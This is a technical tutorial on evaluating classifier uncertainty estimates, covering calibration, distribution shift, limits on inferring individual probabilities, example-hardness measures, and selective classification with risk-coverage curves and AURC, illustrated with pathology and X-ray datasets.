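# Evaluating uncertainty estimates with selective classification and calibration under distribution shift

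## What an uncertainty estimate is and what an evaluation of it must decide

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as tumour or no tumour, the ten digits, or a few hundred animal species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and most of them attach a number to each answer that is supposed to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. This number is an uncertainty estimate, usually called confidence, and high confidence means low uncertainty. People use it to decide whether to act on a prediction or hand the case to a person. An evaluation tests whether the number is good enough for that use. It often has to do so on data that differ from the training data, because developers can rarely train on exactly the kind of data the classifier will later receive.

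Pathologists, for example, examine slices of lymph node tissue for breast cancer that has spread, and the Camelyon17 dataset turns this work into a classification task. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how performance on familiar data relates to performance on unfamiliar data, each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a scanned slide, and the label records whether pathologists marked any pixel in the central 32-by-32 square as tumour. The training set holds 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the test for distribution shift uses 85,054 patches from a different hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts, chose this split because developers of medical software commonly train on patients from a few hospitals and then deploy more broadly. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical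 Image Models?*, similarly trained on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and tested on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. They did so because researchers had studied how such moves reduce accuracy far more than how they affect confidence.

Suppose a classifier trained on data from the first three hospitals outputs "tumour, 95%" for a patch from the new one. Where does the 95% come from, and what would make it correct?

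### From scores to a confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per label. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For label $k$ with logit $z_k$,

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the largest of these values, and the largest value, the maximum softmax probability, serves as the default confidence. Only the gaps between logits matter. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%, so a modest change in the scores can move the confidence a long way. (With two labels it also cannot fall below 50%.)

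The softmax outputs look like probabilities because they sum to one. Training rewards the network for putting a large value on the recorded labels of the training set, but nothing in the formula ties that value to how often the network is right on new inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. On genuine digits that it misread, the average was 86%. They concluded that the softmax number corresponds poorly to confidence in the ordinary sense. They also found that wrong answers tended to get lower numbers than right ones, so the number can still help separate doubtful answers from safe ones. Much of what follows depends on distinguishing between reading the number as a probability and using it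 to rank answers.

Softmax is only one source of confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey many others:

- An ensemble consists of several networks (five is common) that developers train from different random starting points and whose probabilities they average.
- Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of outputs from a single network by switching off a random share of its units on each of many passes over the same input.
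- A separate error predictor learns to output a confidence alongside the label, as in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018).
- A language model can state a percentage in words when a user asks for one, though Gillis and Trappenberg consider such self-reports cheap but fragile.

An evaluator mostly doesn't need to know how an uncertainty estimate was produced, because the same tests apply once every prediction has a number. The exception is a score that isn't on a probability scale, such as an input's distance from the training data. Such a score can rank predictions, but a distance of 14.2 can't be checked for calibration until someone maps distances to probabilities.

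### Three things the number might be about

Suppose a patch has a few dark, crowded cells at its centre that could be tumour or ordinary immune cells. If the hospital's pathologists labelled a great many patches exactly like it, they might label 60% of them "tumour". That 60% is the patch's **true label probability** for "tumour". We write $p(y|x)$ for the true probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$. It depends on the image and on how the labels are produced, but not on any model.

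Given the patch, classifier A outputs "tumour" with 95% confidence, and classifier B outputs "no tumour" with 70% confidence. The **correctness probability** is the chance that a given model's prediction is right for inputs exactly like this one. It is 60% for A and 40% for B, and no classifier can do better than 60% from these pixels. B's chance of error is therefore 20 percentage points higher than necessary, and this excess is its regret. A gave the best available answer, but its confidence is 35 points too high.

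**Example hardness** is how likely an example is to be misclassified, which depends on the classifier. *PyHard* (2021) restates a definition by Smith and colleagues from 2014 that uses a pool of different learning algorithms and counts an example as hard if they frequently get it wrong. Suppose seven out of ten algorithms label the patch "tumour". If the recorded label is also "tumour", the hardness by simple counting is 0.3. It would be 0.7 if the pathologist on duty had recorded "no tumour" for the same pixels.

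An input can also be hard for the model without being ambiguous at all. For example, a second patch shows a tumour that is obvious to any pathologist, but the slide is stained a colour that none of the three training hospitals produced.

| | Ambiguous patch | Clear tumour, unfamiliar stain |
|---|---|---|
| True label probability of "tumour" | 60% | 99% |
| Classifier A's answer and confidence | tumour, 95% | no tumour, 90% |
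| Correctness probability of A's answer | 60% | 1% |
| Hardness over ten algorithms (recorded label: tumour) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented, but the combination is plausible. The patch on which nearly all pathologists agree is by far the harder one for this pool of algorithms. Retraining the pool with slides from the new hospital would probably make that patch much easier for the algorithms, while the 99% agreement among pathologists would not change.

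*Data Complexity* (2023), a study of why some software defects are difficult to predict, points out that an instance's hardness depends on the training set and the algorithm. Averaging over many algorithms removes the dependence on any single one, but researchers still have to choose which algorithms to include. Instead of counting errors across a pool of algorithms, *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), on image models in scientific fields, averages several indicators into one value per example, including how slowly a network learns the example, how often it forgets it during training, and how far the example lies from the typical member of a class. It averages them because a single indicator may only pick out a particular subgroup of the data.

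Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, found no agreed definition of hardness in this literature. They sort hard examples into those that are mislabeled, outside the data's normal range, or valid but rare, and they note that measures which appear to target the same thing had been tested on different kinds of hardness. So a claim that a model "is less confident on harder examples" means little unless it names the measure. A's confidence on the ambiguous patch looks badly inflated if the measure is the first row of the table, but fairly high confidence there looks reasonable if the measure is the last row.

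### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

The two patches illustrate a distinction used throughout the field. The crowded cells are a case of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the data because the label varies even among identical inputs. More training examples will not change that. The unfamiliar stain is a case of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. More data of the right kind can in principle reduce it.

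Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the class of models and the features available to them. Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a given input. The crowded cells, for example, may be too ambiguous to classify from a 96-by-96-pixel patch but clear to someone who can see the rest of the slide.

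A standard way to quantify the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the labels. With two labels, entropy is one bit for a 50/50 prediction and zero for a certain one. The entropy of the averaged prediction counts as the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' separate predictions counts as the aleatoric part. The remainder, which reflects disagreement between the members, counts as the epistemic part. If two networks both output 50% for "tumour", the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one outputs 99% and the other 1%, the average and the total are unchanged, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so about 0.92 bits count as epistemic.

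This calculation uses only the models' own outputs. Two networks trained on data from the same three hospitals may well make the same confident mistake on the new stain, and the "epistemic" figure is then near zero when it should be high. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to the vocabulary on related grounds. They say researchers have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data and the figure that a model computes about itself, and these need not agree. "Epistemic" also has several definitions. They propose separating three things: how uncertain a model is according to its own predictions, how well those predictions compare with an outside reference, and how much the data vary. A model's own uncertainty is then at best an estimate of the other two, with no general guarantee of accuracy,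 and they conclude that it does not show on its own whether anyone can trust the model. Showing that requires some comparison with outside labels.

The cause of the uncertainty matters when deciding what to do next. More labelled slides from the new hospital would help with the unfamiliar stain but would do little for the crowded cells, where a pathologist needs a wider view or another test. The cause matters less when deciding whether to rely on a given prediction, because that depends mainly on how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

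### What changes at the new hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or tune a model and the data people use it on. For example, a new hospital may bring images unlike any in the training set. Koh and colleagues also consider shifts in which familiar groups appear in different proportions.

A shift can also affect the labels. If pathologists at the new hospital have a lower threshold for marking tissue as tumour, the same patch has a higher true probability of being labelled tumour, and a confidence that was exactly right before the move is now wrong. The X-ray study illustrates how easily this can happen. CheXpert labels can be positive, negative or "uncertain". Zhang and colleagues followed a common policy and counted uncertain cases as positive in training, then left them out when they tested on MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, a build-up of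 fluid around the lungs, that removed 133 of 1,835 test images. The exclusion is defensible because an uncertain label gives nothing to score a prediction against, but it leaves the model's confidence untested on the images where it would arguably have been most useful.

### The two practical questions

The new hospital now has a prediction and a confidence for each of its patches. It may want to use the confidences to decide which predictions to withhold and send to a pathologist. For this it needs only their order. If correct predictions mostly have higher confidence than wrong ones, the hospital can set a threshold, accept the predictions above it and review the rest. Letting a classifier abstain in this way is called selective classification.

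A user may also need the stated probabilities to be accurate. Suppose missing a tumour is twenty times as bad as doing a second reading. A second reading is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 5%. If a patch has a stated chance of 3% but a true chance of 8%, the user will wrongly skip the second reading, even if the model ranks the patches in the right order. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a large study of reliability in vision and language models, also treats ranking and calibration as separate tasks.

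Ranking answers by confidence and calibrating those confidences are separate because a model can do one well and the other badly. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of patches and gives every right answer a confidence of 99% and every wrong one 98%. Its confidences separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated, since the answers given 98% are all wrong. If it gave every answer 80% instead, its confidence would match its accuracy but wouldn't help decide which answers to withhold. An evaluator therefore computes a separate score for each property over a whole test set by comparing confidences with recorded labels.

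Neither score measures whether the estimate for a single example is right. If the classifier is 90% sure about one patch and turns out to be wrong, that doesn't disprove the estimate, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. A good score over 85,054 patches also doesn't show whether 90% was the right number for the patch the pathologist is looking at.

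## Why the uncertainty or hardness of one example cannot be observed

Suppose a pathologist at the new hospital labels a patch "tumour". That label would be unsurprising whether the patch's true label probability for "tumour" was 99% or 51%. It is less than twice as likely at 99% as at 51% (0.99/0.51 ≈ 1.9), so it is very weak evidence for the higher value. It doesn't rule out much lower values either, since the exact 95% confidence interval for a probability after one success in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%.

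Choosing the probability that best fits a single observed label doesn't help, because that probability is always 100%, which would imply that no patch is ever ambiguous. More labels for the same patch would help a lot. If the true probability were 51%, ten independent pathologists would all answer "tumour" only about once in 840 tries. A few datasets contain repeated human labels, but most record one label per input.

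The correctness probability for one example can't be observed either. The evaluator sees only whether classifier A's answer was right, and can't tell from that one result whether the answer had a 60% or a 95% chance of being right.

### Whether a single case has a probability at all

The argument so far assumes that the patch has a true probability that we cannot see. Dawid (2018) doubts this in *On Individual Risk*. He examines two ways to define the risk of one individual. One takes frequencies in a group and assigns them to a member, while the other starts with a probability for each individual and works out what these probabilities imply about the group frequencies.

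Dawid gives the example of an insurer using group data to estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The insurer can choose some variables, such as age, sex and smoking, find the people who match Sam on all of them, and use the share who died within a year. A different choice of variables gives a different share, and nothing in the data shows which choice is right. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. It might go away if the share settled down as the insurer added more variables, but Dawid sees little evidence that it does. Such evidence would also be hard to gather, because the matching group shrinks with every added variable until only Sam is left. A patch of tissue has this problem from the start, since normally no other patch matches it on every pixel.

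Starting with individual forecasts and testing them against groups avoids choosing a reference class. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a chance of rain every evening, using a fixed body of information. We compare the forecasts with the weather that follows, never with "true" chances. The average forecast should match the share of rainy days, both overall and within every subset we can pick out using the same information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid reports that if two forecasters use only that information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge. The probabilities then look like facts about the world that the forecasters discover.

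However, the convergence holds only in the long run. A forecaster could typically change the forecasts for a finite set of days and still pass every test, so the tests never determine the forecast for a particular day. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass, either. The forecasts also depend on the information the forecaster uses. Suppose one pathologist sees only the 96-by-96-pixel patch and another sees the whole slide. Among patches whose pixels alone justify a forecast of 60%, the whole slide might justify 98% for some and 5% for others. The whole-slide forecasts must average 60% across these patches, but neither pathologist's forecasts are the only correct probabilities. Someone who believes that every label has a fully determining cause can still accept the 60%, because it describes the uncertainty that remains when only the pixels are known.

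A single case has as many probabilities as it has defensible reference classes on the group-to-individual reading. On the individual-to-group reading, it has one probability for each body of information, and only long sequences of cases can determine that probability. Dawid thinks objective individual risks do not exist, and he rejects closeness to them as a standard for judging his forecasts. He would still use the concept with care, allowing "some limited confidence" in someone's next forecast if their earlier forecasts have passed enough tests as a group.

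The notation $p(y|x)$ specifies that the probability is conditioned only on the input $x$. One can also treat the 60% as a real quantity, the share of pathologists at this hospital who would call these pixels a tumour. This is reasonable, at least where the labelling process is stable, but it doesn't make the number any easier to find.

### Why more data do not help when inputs never repeat

Even if every patch has a true label probability, a developer with 302,436 labelled patches has only one label for each. The developer might still hope to learn the probability for a new patch from all the labelled ones. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) works out how well this can be done without assuming anything about how labels depend on inputs.

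In her setting there are two labels, 0 and 1, and $n$ labelled examples drawn independently from some distribution $P$. For a new input $X$ from the same distribution, a method must output an interval $C(X)$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\{\,p(1|X) \in C(X)\,\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution } P$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the interval must contain the true label probability 90% of the time. This is lenient in one way, because the 90% is an average over new inputs and the method may do much worse on some of them. But it has to hold whatever the distribution is, which is why statisticians call such intervals distribution-free. Barber proved that if no input ever occurs twice, the intervals can't shrink to nothing, however large $n$ becomes (unless the labels are almost free of noise). The proof compares two worlds:

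1. In the noisy world, every patch has a true label probability of 50%, so each label is a coin toss. No two patches are identical.
2. To build the erratic world, draw a very long list of $M$ patches from the noisy world, toss a coin once for each, and write the result down as that patch's permanent label. Every example in the erratic world is a random pick from this list. Each patch now has a true label probability of 0% or 100%, with no pattern to which patches have which.
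3. Give the method $n$ labelled examples and one new patch. Unless some patch comes up twice, both worlds produce the same kind of data: distinct patches with labels that behave like coin tosses. The chance of a repeat is at most about $n^2/M$, and we can make the list long enough for that to be negligible.
4. The method has to work in the erratic world too. In 90% of cases, its interval there must contain the new patch's permanent label, which is 0 or 1.
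5. Since nothing in the data separates the two worlds, the method produces the same intervals in the noisy world. Those intervals must also contain the new patch's label 90% of the time, even though the right answer there is always 50%. The label is a coin toss, so the interval has to contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time.

A small change to the erratic world gives the exact minimum for the interval's average length. Each listed patch now has a permanent true probability instead of a permanent label. This probability is drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, and a coin with that bias is tossed whenever the patch comes up. If no patch repeats, the results again look like fair coin tosses. The interval must contain the uniformly drawn probability 90% of the time, and the chance that it does equals its length, so its average length must be at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method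 that ignores the data could do just as well by outputting "0% to 100%" nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

The bound is weaker when labels are less noisy. For $\alpha$ below one half, if every input has the same true label probability $t$, with $t$ no greater than one half, Barber's minimum average interval length is $1-\alpha/(2t)$ when $t$ is above $\alpha$ and $t/(2\alpha)$ otherwise. At 90% coverage, the minimum is 0.83 for a true probability of 30%, 0.50 for 10% and 0.05 for 1%. Short intervals are therefore possible only for clear-cut inputs, although a user would most want to know the probability for ambiguous ones.

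The theorem implies that labelled data alone can't show that a classifier's 60% is correct. We also need to assume that we aren't in the erratic world, where tumours appear in tissue according to a list of old coin tosses. That world is absurd, but the data can't rule it out, because they would look the same there. The theorem doesn't imply that the 60% is wrong, or even that it is a bad estimate.

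The theorem also applies to the probability that a classifier is correct. For a fixed classifier A, we can replace each label with 1 if A was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is again a binary label, so no assumption-free interval can precisely determine A's chance of being right on a particular ambiguous patch.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of labels instead of a single one, can guarantee that the set contains the recorded label 90% of the time under any distribution. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) notes that anyone can check such a claim by holding back some labelled data and counting how often the set contains the label. Estimates of $p(y|x)$ can't be checked this way because held-back data don't include the true label probabilities.

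The conformal guarantee is also an average over inputs. According to Barber, earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that, for numerical outcomes, no interval of finite length can guarantee 90% coverage at each input separately. She and her co-authors later required 90% coverage only within every sufficiently large group of inputs, and still found a minimum length for the intervals. When binary labels are noisy, even the average guarantee often leads to the set "tumour or no tumour", which always contains the correct label but gives no information about which one it is.

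### When inputs do repeat

Repeated patches can distinguish the noisy world from the erratic one. When a patch appears twice, its two labels disagree half the time in the noisy world and never in the erratic one. Lee and Barber worked out how much repetition is enough to tell the two apart.

The reasoning resembles the birthday problem, in which 23 people have an even chance of a shared birthday because they form 253 pairs. A sample of $n$ examples contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the inputs are spread evenly over $M$ possible values, each pair matches with probability $1/M$, so the sample has roughly $n^2/(2M)$ matching pairs, and repeats become common once $n^2$ exceeds $M$. For uneven distributions, Lee and Barber define $M$ as an effective number of distinct inputs, the number of values needed to account for most of the probability. Distribution-free intervals keep a minimum length if $M$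 is far above $n^2$, but can shrink if $M$ is far below it, with the shortest achievable length proportional to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$.

The figures below assume a million equally likely inputs. The last column omits a constant factor, so it shows only how the length changes.

| Labelled examples | Share of possible inputs seen | Expected matching pairs | Scale of the shortest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
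| 100 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 1 (no shrinkage) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 5,000 | 0.10 |

A sample of 10,000 examples can be useful even when 99% of the possible inputs never appear in it. Lee and Barber start from a guess at the true probabilities, such as the output of a classifier. For each input that repeats, they compare the guess with the input's average label and subtract the part of the gap expected from label noise. Chance decides which inputs repeat, so the error on those inputs indicates the error on the others. They then put an interval of the same width around every guess.

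This has limits even when there are many repeats. The intervals stay wide if the initial guess is poor, and even if it is good, 10% of them may miss, with no way to tell which. More unlabelled data wouldn't reduce the minimum interval length either. Lee and Barber show that it stays the same even for someone who knows exactly how often each input occurs.

For the Camelyon17 training set, $n^2$ is about 91 billion. The effective number of distinct inputs is far larger, because scanner noise alone makes it very unlikely that two tissue patches ever match pixel for pixel. By contrast, a table of patients with five yes-or-no answers and ten age bands has only 320 possible rows, and a few thousand patients would repeat most of them many times. Both results also assume that the new input comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Patches from the new hospital break this assumption,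 and repeated patches from the old hospitals wouldn't show how the new hospital's pathologists label.

### What it takes to get an answer anyway

A developer can rule out the erratic world by assuming a formula for the true label probability. In logistic regression, for example, this probability depends on a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the formula is right, the typical error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, or around half a percentage point for ten features and 302,436 examples (again leaving out constants). If the formula is wrong, the intervals are still narrow but no longer valid.

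A less drastic assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar true label probabilities. The developer can then average the labels of a patch's neighbours. According to Barber, the error under a basic form of this assumption falls as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ features. For the same ten features and the same number of examples, this gives about 35 percentage points, and halving it would take 4,096 times as much data. The error falls faster if the inputs vary along only a few dimensions, as images arguably do. But the developer has to state in advance how smoothly the probabilities vary with the input, because an interval for a fixed input loses its guarantee if this is estimated from the data.

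Evaluators can also create repetition by making inputs coarser. Dawid gives the example of a questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine categories of violence risk. With a large enough sample, the reoffending rate in each category is easy to estimate without assumptions about smoothness or formulas. But the estimate is an average for the category, and it may be far from the figure that more detail about a particular person would justify. Calibration checks have the same limitation, since they group examples by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. They can't detect differences in true probability among examples with equal confidence, which cause grouping loss.

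### How researchers score hardness

Hardness seems easier to observe than uncertainty, because researchers can train models and observe their behavior on an example instead of relying on its single label. Three well-known measures of hardness date from 2019 to 2021.

A **forgetting count** follows a training example while a network learns. Each time the network goes from classifying it correctly to classifying it incorrectly, the count rises by one. An example with the record wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong has a count of two. (An example that the network never gets right has nothing to forget, so it needs a special rule.)

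Computing an example's **consistency score** requires training many networks, each on a different random part of the dataset. The score is the share of correct classifications among the networks that were not trained on that example.

**Prediction depth** measures how early in its layers a network reaches its final prediction for an image, and images for which this happens early count as easy. To compute it, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, record each layer's representations of the training images. For a new image, they find its nearest neighbours among those representations at every layer and take a vote of the neighbours' labels. The depth is the number of layers after which the vote always matches the network's final prediction.

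The forgetting count, the consistency score and prediction depth all depend on the particular kind of network and training set. The first two also depend on the recorded label, so a plain image with a wrong label looks hard. Prediction depth doesn't use the new image's label, so it can be low even when the prediction is wrong. For example, Meng and colleagues found a picture of a truck without a cabin that their network classified as a ship from very early on. A forgetting count exists only for training examples, so it isn't available for patches from a new hospital.

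Meng and colleagues distinguish difficulty for the model from difficulty in the data and difficulty for people. They measure difficulty in the data by counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours in raw pixels have a different label, and difficulty for people by disagreement among human annotators. For some images that people found simple and that had plenty of similar training examples, the network's prediction settled only in its late layers, often because of cluttered backgrounds or text. In a few of the aeroplane pictures that the network got wrong, it seems to have treated the vapour trail as part of a bird. The researchers picked these cases by eye, so the cases show that an image can be hard in one sense and easy in another, but not how often this happens.

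### How far the scores agree

If different hardness measures ranked examples in the same order, they might be measuring a property of the examples. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, tested for such agreement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network 40 times from different random starting points and computed a range of hardness scores for every training image.

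The scores agreed well after averaging over the runs. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation, a single combination accounted for about 85% of the variation and weighted every score nearly equally. Kwok and colleagues interpret this combination as a common notion of difficulty. Some agreement is expected because the average loss, the average accuracy and the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class all come from the same network outputs. But the scores also included measures based on gradients and on disagreement within an ensemble.

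Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, then compared the results with averages from a second set of five runs. An image's rank typically changed by 3% to 10% of the dataset, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 training images. When they used the averages to split the data into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the images changed sides between the two sets. Single runs were much less reliable than the averages, and hard images generally varied more than easy ones. Replacing the individual scores with their shared direction didn't help, because it was about as unstable.

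The scores also depended on the kind of network. For most of the scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell with perfect accuracy whether they came from a ResNet or a VGG, two common designs for image networks. Kwok and colleagues warn against comparing scores across models, because only a minority of images have scores that don't depend on the model. The 85% is therefore good evidence that the measures overlap for a given network and dataset, but much weaker evidence that hardness is a property of the image alone. Most of the scores came from the same networks and recorded labels, so anything odd about either would affect those scores together.

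### Testing the scores on planted hardness

Since the hardness of an example cannot be observed, Seedat and colleagues deliberately made some examples hard. They took datasets with few labelling errors, mainly CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and altered a known share of the examples. Sometimes they changed the labels, at random or to mistakes a person might make, such as labelling a 1 as a 7. In other cases they added noise to images, swapped in pictures from an unrelated dataset, or shifted an image so that part of it was cut off. They then checked whether 13 scoring methods ranked the altered examples as harder than the rest, across eight types of hardness and more than 14,000 combinations of settings.

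No method was good at everything. Random label errors and unrelated pictures were much easier to detect than human-like label errors and unusual but valid images. Methods that track a network's confidence in the labels during training did best overall, while a method based on distance from typical class members detected human-like errors very well. Detection generally got worse as the share of altered examples rose. The confidence-based methods were also among the most stable from run to run. This stability is compatible with the large movements Kwok and colleagues found, because two rankings of 50,000 images can correlate strongly even when many images move thousands of places.

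The benchmark is useful to someone who wants to find mislabelled data and has some idea what kind of errors to expect. But its ground truth is a record of which examples the researchers altered, which nobody has for real data. The record also doesn't measure how hard an example is, so a digit with a little added noise counts as hard even if every network still classifies it correctly, and an ambiguous digit counts as easy if it wasn't altered. Seedat and colleagues also point out that the methods can't identify which type of hardness a dataset contains.

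This matters when an evaluator wants to show that a classifier is less confident on harder examples. If the hardness score comes from the same network as the confidence, some of the correlation between them is there by construction. Taking the score from other networks and averaging it over many runs removes that problem. But if the classifier is 95% confident on a patch with a high hardness score, it may be overconfident or it may have learned something the other networks did not, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score.

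## Scoring the ranking with selective classification

A single label can't show whether 95% was the right confidence for a patch. A few thousand labelled patches can show whether the classifier is right more often where its confidence is higher. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the classifier on every test example and record its confidence and whether its answer matches the recorded label.
2. Sort the predictions from the highest confidence to the lowest.
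3. Accept the top prediction, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. At each step, compute the coverage (the share of predictions accepted so far) and the selective risk (the error rate among them).
4. Plot selective risk against coverage. The result is the risk-coverage curve.

### The ranking to aim for

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and sending a patch to a pathologist has a loss of $d$. If the classifier's answer is correct with probability $q$, accepting it has an expected loss of $1-q$. The hospital should therefore abstain whenever this conditional risk, the chance of error given the input, is greater than $d$. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem for character recognition in the 1950s. If an error is twenty times as bad as a second reading, the threshold is again 5%. Classifier A's answer on the ambiguous patch has only a 60% probability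 of being correct, so the patch should go to a pathologist.

The costs affect the threshold but not the best ranking. Suppose the hospital accepts half of the patches, including one with a correctness probability of 60%, and rejects another with 80%. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing the coverage. Accepting patches from highest to lowest correctness probability leaves no such swap to make, so it gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage. Confidence produces the same order if it rises and falls with the correctness probability, even if the two aren't equal.

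Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, note that the maximum softmax probability would give this ideal ranking if the softmax outputs equalled the true label probabilities. It is therefore a natural baseline, although that condition isn't guaranteed to hold. Evaluators can't observe the probability that a prediction is correct, so they compare the ranking with whether each prediction was correct. A ranking gets the best possible score if it puts every correct prediction ahead of every incorrect one, which even the ideal ranking usually can't do when some inputs are ambiguous.

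### A curve from ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and the ones with the fourth, eighth and tenth highest confidence are wrong.

| Rank | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.1 |
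| 6 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.3 |

The selective risk jumps at each error and then falls as correct predictions are added. At full coverage it equals the ordinary error rate of 30%. Curves from large test sets are smoother, but their left end stays jagged because the risk there is averaged over only a few predictions.

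Curves for real classifiers can have very different shapes. Cattelan and Silva compare three networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. To get the error rate down to 2%, one vision transformer has to reduce its coverage to 36.2%, while another can still cover 61.9%. A third network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never gets below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage its risk even rises as it accepts fewer images. The fault lay in its confidence, not its answers. Cattelan and Silva rescaled each image's logits by their overall size and computed a new confidence from them, without retraining, and the same network then reached 2% error at 55.3% coverage. (Recalibrating the softmax can also reorder predictions when there are more than two labels.)

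If one classifier's curve lies below another's everywhere, the first classifier is better, but if the curves cross, the better one depends on the coverage. People who compare dozens of methods usually want a single number anyway, and several metrics provide one.

### The area under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the selective risks at all coverages, and lower is better. In the example, the ten values sum to 1.532, so the AURC is 0.153.

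This number is hard to interpret without a reference point. A perfect ranking of the same answers would put the three errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10. Its AURC is $(1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10 = 0.065$, which no reordering can improve on. The difference, 0.088, is the **excess AURC**. At the other end, a random ranking has an expected selective risk of 30% at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.300. The **normalised AURC** expresses the excess as a share of the distance between these two:

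$$\frac{0.153-0.065}{0.300-0.065} \approx 0.38$$

Raw areas are hard to compare because they depend on the dataset and the model, so *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports a rescaled area. On this scale, a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

AURC depends on both accuracy and the ranking. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give the example of two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 60% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's 60% predictions never loses. On a large test set, A's AURC is 0.05 and B's is 0.23, so A scores far better even though its confidence contains no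 information about which answers are right.

Excess AURC was an attempt to remove this dependence on accuracy, but it only partly succeeds. Consider a large test set and a classifier with accuracy $a$. Under a perfect ranking, the selective risk is zero up to coverage $a$. Beyond that point, a coverage of $c$ includes a share $c-a$ of errors, so the risk is $(c-a)/c$ and the area is

$$\int_a^1 \frac{c-a}{c}\,dc = (1-a) + a\ln a$$

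A random ranking has an AURC of $1-a$, so its excess AURC is $-a\ln a$, which is about 0.250 at 70% accuracy, 0.095 at 90% and 0.049 at 95%. (With ten predictions at 70% accuracy it is 0.235, because the curve moves in steps.) A 95% accurate classifier with random confidence therefore has a lower excess AURC than the ranking in the example (0.088), although that ranking is much better than random. Galil and colleagues also show that excess AURC is sensitive to accuracy. Normalising corrects this comparison, since the random ranking then scores 1 and the example 0.38.

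AURC also gives a great deal of weight to errors near the top. An error at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every step $k$ from $t$ onwards, so with $N$ predictions it contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{t}+\frac{1}{t+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

In the example, the errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10 contribute 0.110, 0.034 and 0.010. An error at rank 1 would contribute 0.293, nearly twice the AURC of the whole example. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the large-sample limit of an error's weight as $-\ln(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the share of predictions with lower confidence. In that limit, an error with higher confidence than 99% of predictions counts 6.6 times as much as one in the middle.

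### Failure AUROC

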